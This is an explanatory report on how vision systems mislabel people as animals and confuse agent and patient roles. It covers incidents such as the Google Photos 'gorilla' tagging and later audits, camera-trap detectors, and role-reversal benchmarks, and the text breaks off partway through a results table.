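# Misclassification in vision systems: confusing people, animals and their roles, and finding the cause afterwards

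## What is a misclassification, and what does it mean to confuse roles?

A vision system is a computer program that describes what is in an image or a stream of images from a camera. Nearly all current vision systems are learned, which means that engineers adjust millions or billions of numerical parameters until the program's outputs match the labels or captions on a large set of example images, instead of writing rules for what a dog looks like. The program then applies those parameters to new images, and some of its outputs are wrong. A misclassification, in the narrow sense, is an output that puts a thing in the wrong category, such as "animal" for a person. The next section covers real cases of that mistake.

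A vision system can also make a role error, in which it identifies everything correctly but confuses who is doing what. For example, it may recognize a man and a dog but report that the dog is leading the man when the man is leading the dog. The usual accuracy figures for object recognition do not measure these errors, because object recognition systems identify objects without describing their roles.

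### From pixels to an output

To a computer, a colour image is a block of numbers: height by width by three colour channels. A classifier turns that block into one score for each label on a fixed list, and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With three labels and scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of label i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose a photograph of a man gets the scores 2.0 for "person", 1.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "sheep". The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 0.37, which add up to 12.24, so the probabilities come out at 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. Now suppose the man puts up a fur-trimmed hood, and this raises the "dog" score to 2.5 while the other scores stay put. The probabilities become 0.37 for "person", 0.61 for "dog" and 0.02 for "sheep".

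"Person" lost even though its score did not change, because the probabilities of all the labels must add up to one. For the same reason, the system must divide that total among person, dog and sheep even when the photograph shows an empty road, unless the designers included a "none of these" label. A probability of 0.61 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other labels listed. Only testing can show whether such outputs are right 61 per cent of the time.

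A classifier of this kind gives one answer for the whole image. An object detector gives a list of objects, each with a rectangle (the bounding box), a label and a confidence score. To decide whether a predicted box has found a real object, evaluators usually measure intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box and the object's true box, divided by the total area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one is 25 pixels to the side of the other, the IoU is 0.6. At 50 pixels, it falls to 0.33. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for sorting detector errors, counts a match when the IoU exceeds 0.5 and the label is correct.

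A second threshold applies to the confidence score. Precision is the share of detections above this cut-off that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that those detections find. If a set of test images contains ten people, a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 might return eight "person" boxes, seven of them correct, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.1, it might return fifteen boxes, nine of them correct, which raises recall to 0.9 and lowers precision to 0.6. Which setting is better depends on the use. Adeniji et al. (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, chose 0.10 to get the broadest set of candidate detections to analyse. A vehicle that braked for every detection at that level might often stop for shadows. When a detector "misses" a man, the network may well have produced a box around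 him with a confidence of 0.35, which a cut-off of 0.5 then removed.

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text together, and the kind most relevant here answers in sentences. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models consist of a vision encoder, a small network called a merger, and a large language model (Qwen, 2025). The encoder first cuts the image into patches. *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, gives 16 by 16 pixels as a typical patch size (Vo, 2026). The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), then updates each vector using the others, so that it also carries information about the patch's surroundings. The merger combines every two-by-two block of vectors into one "visual token" of the size that the language model accepts. With 16-pixel patches, an image 448 pixels on a side would give 784 patches and 196 visual tokens.

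What happens next is surprisingly plain. In the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors simply go into the language model's context in the way the vector for any word would. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(t₁ | image, question) × p(t₂ | image, question, t₁) × p(t₃ | image, question, t₁, t₂) × …

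Each factor is again a softmax, this time over the model's entire vocabulary. Newer models keep this layout even when their training differs. Qwen3.5 is trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds on it, still describes a vision encoder whose tokens enter the stream of language tokens. Other VLMs generate no text and return only a score for how well a caption fits an image. They usually use contrastive training, which a later section explains.

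A detector outputs a box for the man and a box for the dog, but doesn't record who is pulling whom. A VLM's sentence can state that relation, but only through the choice and order of its words, and each word depends on the words before it as well as on the image.

### Five errors in one picture

A photograph might show a man in a red jacket standing at the side of a road and pulling a brown dog back from the kerb by its lead. A bicycle leans on a wall behind them. A vision system can get this picture wrong in at least five ways.

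| Error | A report that contains it |
|---|---|
| Missed object | There is a man in a red jacket. (No dog.) |
| Phantom object | There are a man and two dogs. (The second "dog" is the bicycle's shadow.) |
| Class error | There are two dogs. (One of the two boxes surrounds the man.) |
| Misbound attribute | A man is pulling back a dog in a red jacket. |
| Role error | A dog is pulling back a man in a red jacket. |

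Detector research has established names for errors that concern single objects. Bolya and colleagues distinguish missed ground truth, background errors, classification errors, duplicate boxes and slightly misplaced boxes. The same scheme works for VLMs that are asked for boxes, as in *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026). Bolya and colleagues count a class error once, and reserve "missed" for objects that no classification or localization error already covers. Even so, a "dog" box around the man both adds a false dog and leaves a real person unreported. Reporting "two dogs" therefore has the same consequence for any rule about people as reporting "one dog, nobody else", although the detector located the man only in the first case.

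A model can misbind an attribute only when an image contains at least two things and the attribute belongs to just one of them. *Do Vision-and-Language Transformers Learn Grounded Predicate-Noun Dependencies?* (Nikolaus, Salin and colleagues, 2022) tests for this error. One of its images shows a man in a hat next to someone else who wears glasses, and the model has to choose "A man is wearing a hat" over "A man is wearing glasses". Each item has a counterpart in which the right and wrong sentences are swapped, and a model scores only if it gets both right, so guessing would earn 25 per cent. The caption-matching model CLIP scored 20 per cent and ViLBERT scored 28. When the researchers cropped each image to show only the person in question, CLIP rose to 59 per cent and ViLBERT to 66. This means the models could often match "man" and "glasses" to parts of the image, but often connected the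 attribute to the wrong person when a second person was in view. These models date from 2019 to 2021, so the percentages are out of date. Cropping out the second person is still a good way to distinguish misbinding from a failure to recognise what is in the image.

Role errors are also different from mistakes about the action. *VALSE* (2021), a benchmark for models that match images with text, separated the two by using two kinds of false caption. One kind replaced the verb, changing "a man shouts at a woman" to "a man smiles at a woman". The other, an "actant swap", kept the verb and both people but switched their roles, so that the woman shouted at the man. Only a failure on the swapped captions counts as a role error here.

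A confusion matrix shows why ordinary scoring does not detect role confusion. The matrix is a table with a row for each true label and a column for each reported label, and correct answers lie on the diagonal. In an invented test of 100 pictures, each picture shows one man and one dog. The man pulls the dog in 50 of them, and the dog pulls the man in the other 50. The system being tested captions all 100 "a man is pulling a dog".

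| True object | Reported "man" | Reported "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 100 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 100 |

Accuracy per object is 200 out of 200. Count who is doing the pulling, on the same sentences, and the matrix looks like this:

| True puller | Reported puller "man" | Reported puller "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 50 | 0 |
| Dog | 50 | 0 |

The system has misdescribed half of the scenes. If the test set had been ordinary street photographs, with the man pulling in, say, 95 of the 100, the same useless system would have scored 95 per cent on roles too. A role test therefore has to include enough reversed scenes. The section on how often models mistake who is doing what to whom gives the rates from such tests.

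### Agent and patient

Linguists and psychologists call the participant that performs an action the agent and the participant that undergoes it the patient. The agent is not always the grammatical subject. In "the dog was pulled back by the man", the dog is the subject but also the patient. When a VLM is tested, treating the first noun as the agent will therefore get many English sentences right by luck. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) guards against this by testing each event with both agent-first and patient-first sentences.

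A thing's role depends on its relation to something else and is not a property of the thing itself. Isasi-Isasmendi, Andrews and colleagues (2023) write in *The Agent Preference in Visual Event Apprehension* that the specific relationship between the two participants defines the action. Hafri, Bonner and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example in *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*. A cat on a mat and a mat on a cat involve the same objects and the same relation, but they are very different scenes. Their experiments suggest that human vision represents such roles separately from the objects in them. People looking for a photograph of a phone in a basket mistakenly responded to a knife in a cup more often than to a marker on a garbage can.

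A close-up of the man's face or the dog's coat will not show who is pulling, so the evidence has to come from how the two bodies are positioned relative to each other. One cue is contact, here through a lead that runs from a hand to a collar. Posture and gaze also help, though posture is not decisive. Chen and Trueswell, in *Searching for Events*, describe a typical agent as facing the other person with limbs outstretched, and a typical patient as facing away with arms down. Some of the pictures in their experiments, which came from an earlier study, showed patients who stood like agents. Viewers asked to find the picture that matched a spoken sentence looked at the right one less when its patient had this misleading posture, but the effect was small and came late.

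Motion alone can be enough to show which object is acting on another. In *To act or be acted upon*, Knowlton, Schwitzgebel and Hafri (2026) showed people brief animations of two coloured circles and asked questions such as whether purple was launching orange. The circles had no limbs or faces, so viewers could tell which one acted only from the timing and direction of movement.

A photograph doesn't record that movement, which is why some actions are harder than others in still images. Abtahi and Maksud made 192 pictures of a person in red and a person in blue, covering twelve actions, and found that several models had trouble with chasing. They suggest that a single frame doesn't show clearly who is chasing whom. That can be only part of the explanation. Two of their eight main models named the chaser correctly in all 16 chasing pictures, so the pictures do contain usable cues. InternVL3.5-8B,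 a smaller open-weight model, was right in only one of the 16, while random guessing would get about eight. A score so far below chance suggests that the model was consistently reversing the roles rather than lacking information.

People recognize roles very quickly. In an experiment that *Thematic roles* reviews, adults saw scenes such as a girl pushing a boy for 37 milliseconds and could tell better than chance whether the boy was performing the action. *Visual Semantic Role Labeling* (2015) proposed a corresponding task for computer vision, in which a system names the action in an image and also locates its agent and the objects in its other roles. The difficulty for a learned system is that men usually lead dogs, so a guess from general expectation is right most of the time. Such guesses no longer help when a scene reverses the usual roles, as with the animals in human roles in *Seeing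 vs. Believing* (2026).

### Rules, violations and records

A wrong description does harm when a system acts on it. Suppose a delivery robot is on the pavement next to the man and his dog, and it must stay at least 1.5 metres from people and half a metre from animals. A rule that the system must not break is called a constraint. The percept is what the robot's perception component reports about the scene, which may differ from what is there. If the percept is "two dogs", the robot can pass the man at 0.8 metres for two seconds and still be far enough away according to its percept. Those two seconds are a violation, which is an interval in which the constraint is broken in the world, whatever the percept was.

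The log is the time-stamped record of sensor data, percepts, decisions and actions. Post-hoc analysis means examining a failure after it has happened, and it may use the log, a replay of the recorded situation, further tests, or the internals of the model. Logs are most useful when someone has planned for such analysis. *An Entry Point for Formal Methods* (2010) recommends writing requirements so that a program can check them against the logged events.

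Monitoring during operation is a different activity. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an online monitor, which checks events while the system runs, from an offline monitor, which checks a recorded trace afterwards. The online monitor can raise an alarm early enough for someone to intervene, but it slows the system down. The offline monitor adds little load beyond the logging and can move back and forth along the trace, but it finds the violation too late to prevent it. In this report, post-hoc analysis includes offline monitoring and also looks for the cause.

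Both depend on what they can observe. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, models an observer as someone who sees only part of each event, and allows a monitor three verdicts: the property holds, the property fails, or the observations so far do not decide it. Bollig also constructs a system in which an error does not change the visible events, so no observer can establish that it occurred. The delivery robot is in nearly the same position if its monitor and log receive only the percepts, because two real dogs and one misread man could produce the same entries. If the log also contains the camera frames and distance readings, an analyst can find the man in the picture from the moment of passing and compare the measured 0.8 metres with the rule for people.

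## When have vision systems labelled people as animals, or animals as people?

The best-known case involves Google's Photos app, which was released in May 2015 and automatically tagged uploaded pictures. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, discovered that the app had tagged photographs of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". WBEZ's *Why Google ‘Thought’ This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* reports that the label appeared on every picture he had taken with this friend, and that Google dealt with it within 14 hours of his complaint on Twitter.

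The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) reports that Yonatan Zunger, the Google executive who replied to Alciné, promised longer-term work on the words the software applies to photos of people and on its recognition of dark-skinned faces. NDTV quotes his partial explanation that faces may be obscured and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He said that, for similar reasons, Google had earlier had a problem with tagging people of all races as dogs. If that is right, the software was already prone to confusing people with animals, and in Alciné's pictures the error took the form of an old racist insult.

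Other products made the same mistake. In May 2015, Flickr's automatic tagging labelled pictures of Black people "ape" and "animal", NDTV reports. Some years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to an unnamed former Google employee in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The employee said Google fixed the fault before customers had the feature.

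In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril describes a Berlin lawyer whose iPhone 8 had filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". Given two pictures of cartoon characters that differed in skin tone, the phone labelled both "People" but only the darker one "Animal". Software that can attach several labels to a picture can correctly label a person and still add an offensive animal label. Google's Vision service behaved similarly, using the label "Mammal". When Kayser-Bril tested other cartoon characters on it, a dark overlay on the skin usually produced an animal label.

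If changing one thing changes the label, that is good evidence that the thing matters. But an overlay alters contrast as well as skin colour, and these were drawings, so the test doesn't give an error rate for photographs. A white colleague of Kayser-Bril's also reported that her children had been labelled "Animal".

In September 2021, the public learned that Facebook had asked viewers of a video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. The Daily Mail had uploaded the video in June 2020. NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that Facebook apologised, switched off the topic recommendations and said it was investigating the cause. The prompt alone doesn't show whether the topic came from the images, from text around the video or from other data Facebook had recorded about it.

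### What happened to the gorilla label

Google's lasting response was to block certain search terms. For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), WIRED loaded 40,000 images, many of animals, into Google Photos. Searches for pandas and poodles worked, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked all four terms. "Baboon" and "orangutan" still worked, as did "capuchin" and "colobus" if the user left out the word "monkey".

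Five years later The New York Times repeated the test with 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. It also no longer found baboons or orangutans, so the block had apparently grown since 2018. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm.

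Apple Photos also failed to find most primates, although a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape, because it could read the word on the roll. Apple declined to comment. If Apple was blocking the term, it had probably done so for several years by then. A blog post, *suggested searches in apple photos* (2019), describes a search for "gorilla" that found nothing in a collection that contained gorillas. Amazon's photo search returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found none of the animals the reporters tried.

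There seems to have been no comparable test since 2023. The AI Incident Database's public record of the Google case, *Incident 16*, lists 23 reports, the latest of which is the Times article. Google Photos has since added a search tool called Ask Photos, which runs on Google's Gemini model. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints about inaccurate results, but complaints can't replace a test. Google Photos still blocks search words for other subjects. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "cannabis" or "weed" but found the same pictures by searching for "hemp".

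### Why removing a label hides the error

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a man the scores 2.4 for "gorilla", 2.0 for "person" and 0.5 for "dog". The softmax formula turns these into probabilities of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08, so the output is "gorilla". If an engineer deletes "gorilla" from the list of labels, the same formula gives 0.82 for "person" and 0.18 for "dog". The output is now correct, but the two remaining scores and the parameters that produced them have not changed.

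Another man might score 2.4 for "gorilla", 1.5 for "person" and 1.8 for "dog". Deleting the "gorilla" label would change his result from "gorilla" to "dog". The deletion also creates the opposite error, because a real gorilla with scores of 5.0 for "gorilla", 1.0 for "person" and 0.5 for "dog" would now be labelled a person, with a probability of 0.62.

An engineer can avoid that last result by leaving the classifier alone and suppressing the word afterwards, so that a gorilla gets no label. Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with a photo, seems to have worked like this in 2023. The New York Times found that it would not name a gorilla but did show photographs of other gorillas as visual matches, so the software could evidently recognise them. Nobody outside Google could check whether it still confused some people with gorillas, because the block would also have hidden those mistakes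 from users. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated to the Times that Google and Apple could by then distinguish people from other primates but did not want to risk their reputations on it.

There is a reasonable case for the block in a photo album, where a missing label does almost no harm. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported it, at least for a while, because few people need to find gorillas and a single mistake does great harm. WIRED gives 500 million users for Google Photos in 2018. If each had stored 100 pictures of people, an error rate of one in a million would still have meant 50,000 pictures of people labelled as apes. The same approach wouldn't work for a robot that has to keep different distances from people and animals, because it has to tell which is in front of it.

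Raising a label's confidence cut-off is a milder way to suppress it. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that in 2020 Google's Vision service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun", and that Google responded by adjusting the confidence scores for firearms. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher who tried several more images, thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. Testing for bias takes many images, with errors counted separately for each group of people.

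### The CLIP audit

OpenAI's researchers made such a count for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Anyone can turn CLIP into a classifier by writing a caption for each category, and the caption that fits an image best becomes its label. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. There were 14 labels for people, one for men and one for women in each of seven race categories. The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

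CLIP put 4.9 per cent of the pictures, or about 490 faces, in a non-human class (confidence interval 4.6 to 5.4 per cent). The rate was 14.4 per cent for pictures in the Black category, 7.6 per cent in the Indian category, 5.5 per cent in the White category and 0.0 per cent in the East Asian category. Crime labels were instead most common in the White and Indian categories, at 24.9 and 24.4 per cent.

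The system often gave young people crime-related or non-human labels, so the researchers repeated the test with an added label, "child". The share of people aged 3 to 9 who received a crime-related or non-human label then fell from 35.0 to 4.3 per cent. The share fell from 29.5 to 14.7 per cent among those aged 10 to 19, but only from 13.9 to 13.4 per cent among people in their thirties.

Adding "child" helped because the system picks the label whose caption best matches the picture, and all 14 of the original labels for people described men and women. Suppose a picture of a five-year-old boy has a similarity of 0.21 to the caption for "animal" and at most 0.20 to any caption about a man. The system labels him an animal. If the caption for "child" scores 0.24, adding it to the list corrects the output. A caption about a child fits a 17-year-old less well and a 35-year-old man hardly at all,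 which would explain why the gain shrank with age.

### Does the list of labels create the error?

Since one extra word removed so many errors, the test itself may have caused them by forcing a choice from a list full of insults. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) shows how much the choice of labels can affect the result. It kept the seven hostile labels but replaced the 14 labels for people with a single one, "human being". The images were 597 studio portraits of people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. OpenAI's CLIP matched only 13.4 per cent of them to "human being", when picking at random from the eight labels would give 12.5 per cent.

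CLIP labelled most of the other portraits "suspicious person", so the 87 per cent figure is not the rate at which it called people animals. The result also doesn't mean that CLIP cannot recognise a face, because people seldom caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", and small differences in similarity between image and caption have large effects on the probabilities. The test multiplied each similarity by 100 before applying the softmax, so a lead of 0.01 made one label 2.7 times as probable as another.

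Having to choose from a fixed list of labels doesn't fully explain these errors. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, the list had 14 labels for people, covering men and women of every race category, yet CLIP ranked an animal label above all of them for some adults. CLIP used the same list for everyone, but the rate of non-human labels ranged from 0.0 to 14.4 per cent across groups. Some labels for people may have suited certain groups less well than others, but that would also be a fault in how the model matches words to faces.

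*DataComp* (2023), a project that compares training datasets, provides a better test. It repeated the audit on two of its own CLIP-style models, running the non-human labels separately from the crime-related ones, and the non-human rates fell almost to zero.

| FairFace category | CLIP, 2021 | DataComp, filtered data | DataComp, with added sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
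| Indian | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Dropping the crime labels cannot have caused this fall, because for any one model it can only raise the non-human count or leave it unchanged. If "gorilla" has the highest score on the longer list, it also has the highest score on the shorter one, and some pictures that would have been labelled "thief" may now be labelled "gorilla". The improvement must come from the models, or perhaps from differences in how the researchers worded the captions. The new test still included animal labels, but almost nobody received one. On UTKFace, another set of face photographs, the highest rate for any group was 0.2 per cent.

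The same models did badly on crime-related labels, and the one with added data sources gave them to 35.3 per cent of the faces in the Southeast Asian category. A model can stop labelling people as animals and still give them other insulting labels, so an audit that pools all harmful labels provides little information about this particular error. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that CLIP and BLIP-2 were four to seven times as likely to attach harmful labels to people with darker skin as to people with lighter skin, but that ratio is for harmful labels overall.

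It is also harder to count how often people are mislabelled as animals outside face datasets. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) treats "dog" as a harmful label on a set of face videos but only as "possibly non-human" on everyday photographs. An everyday photograph of a man may also have a dog in it, so someone has to look at the image to tell whether the label is wrong.

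No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often today's vision-language models mistake people for animals, so the current rate is unknown. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in a large training set and reviews earlier work on crime labels, but it does not measure this rate. General progress since 2021 makes a figure like 14.4 per cent very unlikely on clear portraits, but showing that the error is rare would take a large test. Even if a model made no such mistake in 10,000 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent, and portraits are easier to classify than other pictures.

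### Wildlife cameras

Wildlife biologists have to tell people from animals when they sort pictures from camera traps, which take a picture when something moves. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) describes MegaDetector, which many of them use to draw boxes around animals, people and vehicles. They use it mainly to weed out blank images.

MegaDetector's errors are usually reported as precision and recall for each class. These don't count confusions between people and animals, but they set an upper limit on how many there can be. *Improving Generalization Performance of YOLOv8 for Camera Trap Object Detection* (2024) cites an evaluation with a confidence cut-off of 0.9, in which MegaDetector had 99 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall for people, and 82 and 92 per cent for animals. Excluding cases where one body got two boxes, at most 5 per cent of the people were labelled as animals, and at most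 8 per cent of the animals as people. The true figures are probably much lower, since the detector will have missed some people and animals entirely. A table of true against predicted classes would show the exact figures. One may exist for MegaDetector or for SpeciesNet, Google's species classifier for camera-trap pictures, but these evaluations rarely focus on it.

The 99 per cent precision for people wouldn't hold everywhere, either. If cameras at a remote reserve recorded 10,000 animals and 50 people in a season, and the detector mistook just 0.5 per cent of the animals for people, it would report 50 people who were not there, alongside the 47 or 48 real ones it found. About half of its detections of people would be animals. A reserve using them to warn of poachers would get many false alarms, while the same detector would have high precision beside a busy footpath.

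The confidence cut-off for accepting a detection also affects how many errors a system makes. *Removing Human Bottlenecks in Bird Classification Using Camera Trap Images* (2023) cites independent tests of a detector for animals, people and vehicles. At a cut-off of 0.65, it had 98 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall for animals. At 0.1, precision fell to 95 per cent and recall rose to 97 per cent. For every thousand animals present, the lower cut-off finds 40 more but adds roughly 32 false detections, any of which could be a person.

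Darkness makes it harder to identify an animal's species than to detect the animal. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019), researchers ran an early version of MegaDetector on 4.8 million images from Idaho. It found animals in night pictures that human reviewers would have missed without brightening the image. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) combines MegaDetector with a classifier for African species. On datasets from outside its training data, the detector missed the animal in only 1.6 per cent of images. The classifier most often confused animals of similar shape, often in infrared night pictures. For example, it labelled 93 impala as common duikers and 90 spotted hyenas as jackals. Infrared pictures lack natural colour, so the classifier has to rely on outline and texture. They also don't show the colour of a person's clothes, but these figures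 don't measure how that affects confusion between people and animals.

Partial views cause problems for both the classifier and the people who score it. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* reports 904 false positives in one test of the full pipeline. Of these, 854 were boxes that matched nothing in the human annotations. Many of these boxes contained partial views or real animals that no annotator had marked, so some of the measured error came from missing annotations. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for 31 classes in the UK, lists partial bodies and infrared images among the variations within a class. The detector's overall precision of 0.988 and recall of 0.965 combine results from hard and easy images.

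Published misclassification rates by distance are harder to find. A person who is 400 pixels tall in an image at 5 metres is 100 pixels tall at 20 metres and 40 at 50 metres, where a crouching hiker and a deer may differ by only a few pixels.

The effect of mistaking a person for an animal depends on the rest of the pipeline. *GreenCrossingAI* notes that many research groups add a species classifier to MegaDetector. If MegaDetector boxes the crouching hiker as an "animal" and the classifier's list contains only animals, the classifier will label the hiker as one of those species.

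## How often do models mistake who is doing what to whom?

How often models make this mistake depends mostly on whether the scene is a usual one. Most of the vision-language models that researchers tested in 2026 named the agent correctly more than 95% of the time when the picture showed two people and either could just as well be pushing or feeding the other. On pictures that reverse the usual roles, several small models that anyone can download chose the wrong description more often than the right one. Rewording the question can also change one model's score by more than 30 points.

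### Two captions with the same words

A test of roles is only useful if a model can't pass it by recognising objects alone. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is such a test, with 400 pairs of photographs. The two captions for each pair contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and chose the photographs.

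The models in this test return a number s(C, I) for how well caption C fits image I. Suppose C₀ is "a man pulling a dog" and I₀ is the photograph it describes, while C₁ and I₁ are the caption and photograph with the roles reversed. A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both photographs:

s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)

It earns the image score if it picks the right photograph for both captions:

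s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀)

The group score requires all four comparisons to be correct, which means that both correct pairings must score higher than both wrong ones. A model that returned random numbers would achieve this 16.7 per cent of the time, because there are six equally likely choices for the two highest-scoring pairings and only one is right. The same model would earn the text score 25 per cent of the time, and the image score just as often.

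A model can pass the text score and still fail the image score. Suppose it gives I₀, the photograph of the man pulling the dog, a score of 0.30 with the right caption and 0.29 with the wrong one, and gives I₁, the photograph of the dog pulling the man, 0.27 with the right caption and 0.26 with the wrong one. The right caption scores higher for each photograph, so the model passes the text score. But it fails the image score because "a dog pulling a man" scores higher with I₀ (0.29) than with I₁ (0.27), perhaps only because the man and dog are larger in I₀.

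People scored 89.5 per cent on text, 88.5 on images and 85.5 on groups. The best model scores were 38.0 on text (UNITER), 20.5 on images (FLAVA) and 14.5 on groups (VinVL). CLIP scored 30.8, 10.5 and 8.0. Every model scored below chance on both images and groups.

Those results are four years old, and they cover more than role errors. In 141 of the 400 pairs, the captions swap objects, as with the plants and the lightbulb, which comes closest to exchanging roles. VinVL's group score on these was 14.2 per cent, against 88.7 for people. Most of the other pairs move a verb, adjective or preposition. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) also cites a finding that 19.5 per cent of the pairs need complex reasoning and 12.5 per cent have unusual wording, so a model can fail a pair for reasons unrelated to roles. Winoground is also awkward to run on models that write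 text, because they don't directly return a matching score. Newer tests ask these models multiple-choice questions instead.

### When the true description is the unusual one

CAIT, the test set in *Seeing vs. Believing*, consists of 400 generated pictures in which the participants have swapped their usual roles. In 145 of them (36.25 per cent), people and animals swap roles. The animal is in charge of the person in 89 of these and looks after the person in the other 56, as when a bear cub bottle-feeds a zookeeper. Another 145 pictures show only people, such as a small boy guiding his parent. Predator and prey swap roles in 72, and an object acts on a living thing in the remaining 38.

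The researchers chose 318 verbs from VerbNet, a catalogue of English verbs, to make the pictures. Each verb had to name an action that a viewer can recognise in a still picture, and its meaning had to change when the participants swapped places. They kept "chase" but excluded "play with", because if a cat plays with a dog, the dog is usually playing with the cat. For each verb, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote ordinary sentences and a swapped version of each. A human reviewer removed the nonsensical swaps and decided whether the picture should be realistic or a cartoon, and whether the new agent needed human-like features to perform the action. GPT-4o-mini then expanded the swapped sentence into a detailed description, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-image drew it, and people removed the pictures that didn't clearly show the reversal.

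For each picture, the person or model chooses which of two sentences describes it better, the ordinary one or the swapped one. The swapped one is always right. Five people aged 15 to 59 averaged 94.8 per cent, taking 3.7 seconds per picture. Four proprietary models came fairly close: Grok 4.3 scored 89.3 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.5, Claude Opus 4.6 86.3 and GPT-5.4 80.5. Eight open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, all tuned to answer requests directly, scored between 32.8 and 47.5 per cent.

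At least three of these eight models scored below chance, although *Seeing vs. Believing* describes all eight scores as chance level. Chance is 50 per cent with two options, so a model that guessed on all 400 questions would get about 200 right and rarely fewer than 180. Qwen3-VL-8B got 152 right, and Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma-3-4B each got 131. These three tended to choose the ordinary sentence despite the picture, rather than guessing. Researchers attribute this to the language prior, which is the likelihood a model assigns to a sentence from text statistics alone.

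LLaVA-NeXT-7B is the exception at 47.5 per cent, probably because it answered with the same letter most of the time, which is right about half the time whatever the picture shows. The researchers also computed F1, which combines precision and recall and drops well below accuracy when a model gives one letter much more often than the other. LLaVA-NeXT's F1 was only 34.9 per cent. For Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy and F1 were almost equal (32.8 and 32.6 per cent), so favouring one letter can't explain its errors.

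On the 145 pictures with people and animals, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 42.1 per cent of the time, Gemma-3-12B 43.4 and Qwen3-VL-4B 31.7. Qwen3-VL-8B did worse on pictures of people only, at 29.7 per cent, and reached 50.0 on pairs of animals. One might have expected a bear cub with a baby bottle to confuse it more than a boy leading his mother. But the difference between a boy leading and a mother leading can come down to who is half a step ahead, which leaves more room for expectation to decide. (The breakdown by scene type is unreliable for two other models, Kimi-VL and InternVL3.5-8B. Their figures there imply overall scores of about 33 per cent, while the main results give 68.3 and 54.5.)

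The researchers also had each model describe the picture freely, and gave only that description to stronger models, which chose between the two sentences. With Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions, the stronger models chose correctly 76.2 per cent of the time, twice as often as Qwen3-VL-8B did when it answered the question itself. Its descriptions evidently contained the right roles in many cases where its answers did not. Gemma-3-12B's descriptions led to the right answer only 59.6 per cent of the time. It is disputed whether the fault lies in perception or in the language model (see the section on architecture and training objective).

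### What happens when the model writes before it answers

The scores so far come from a prompt that told the model to reply with only a letter. *Seeing vs. Believing* also tried a prompt that asked for a brief analysis first, and a longer, structured prompt that asked the model to describe the picture, explain what each option meant and compare the two.

| Correct on CAIT (%) | Letter only | Analysis first | Structured prompt |
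|---|---|---|---|
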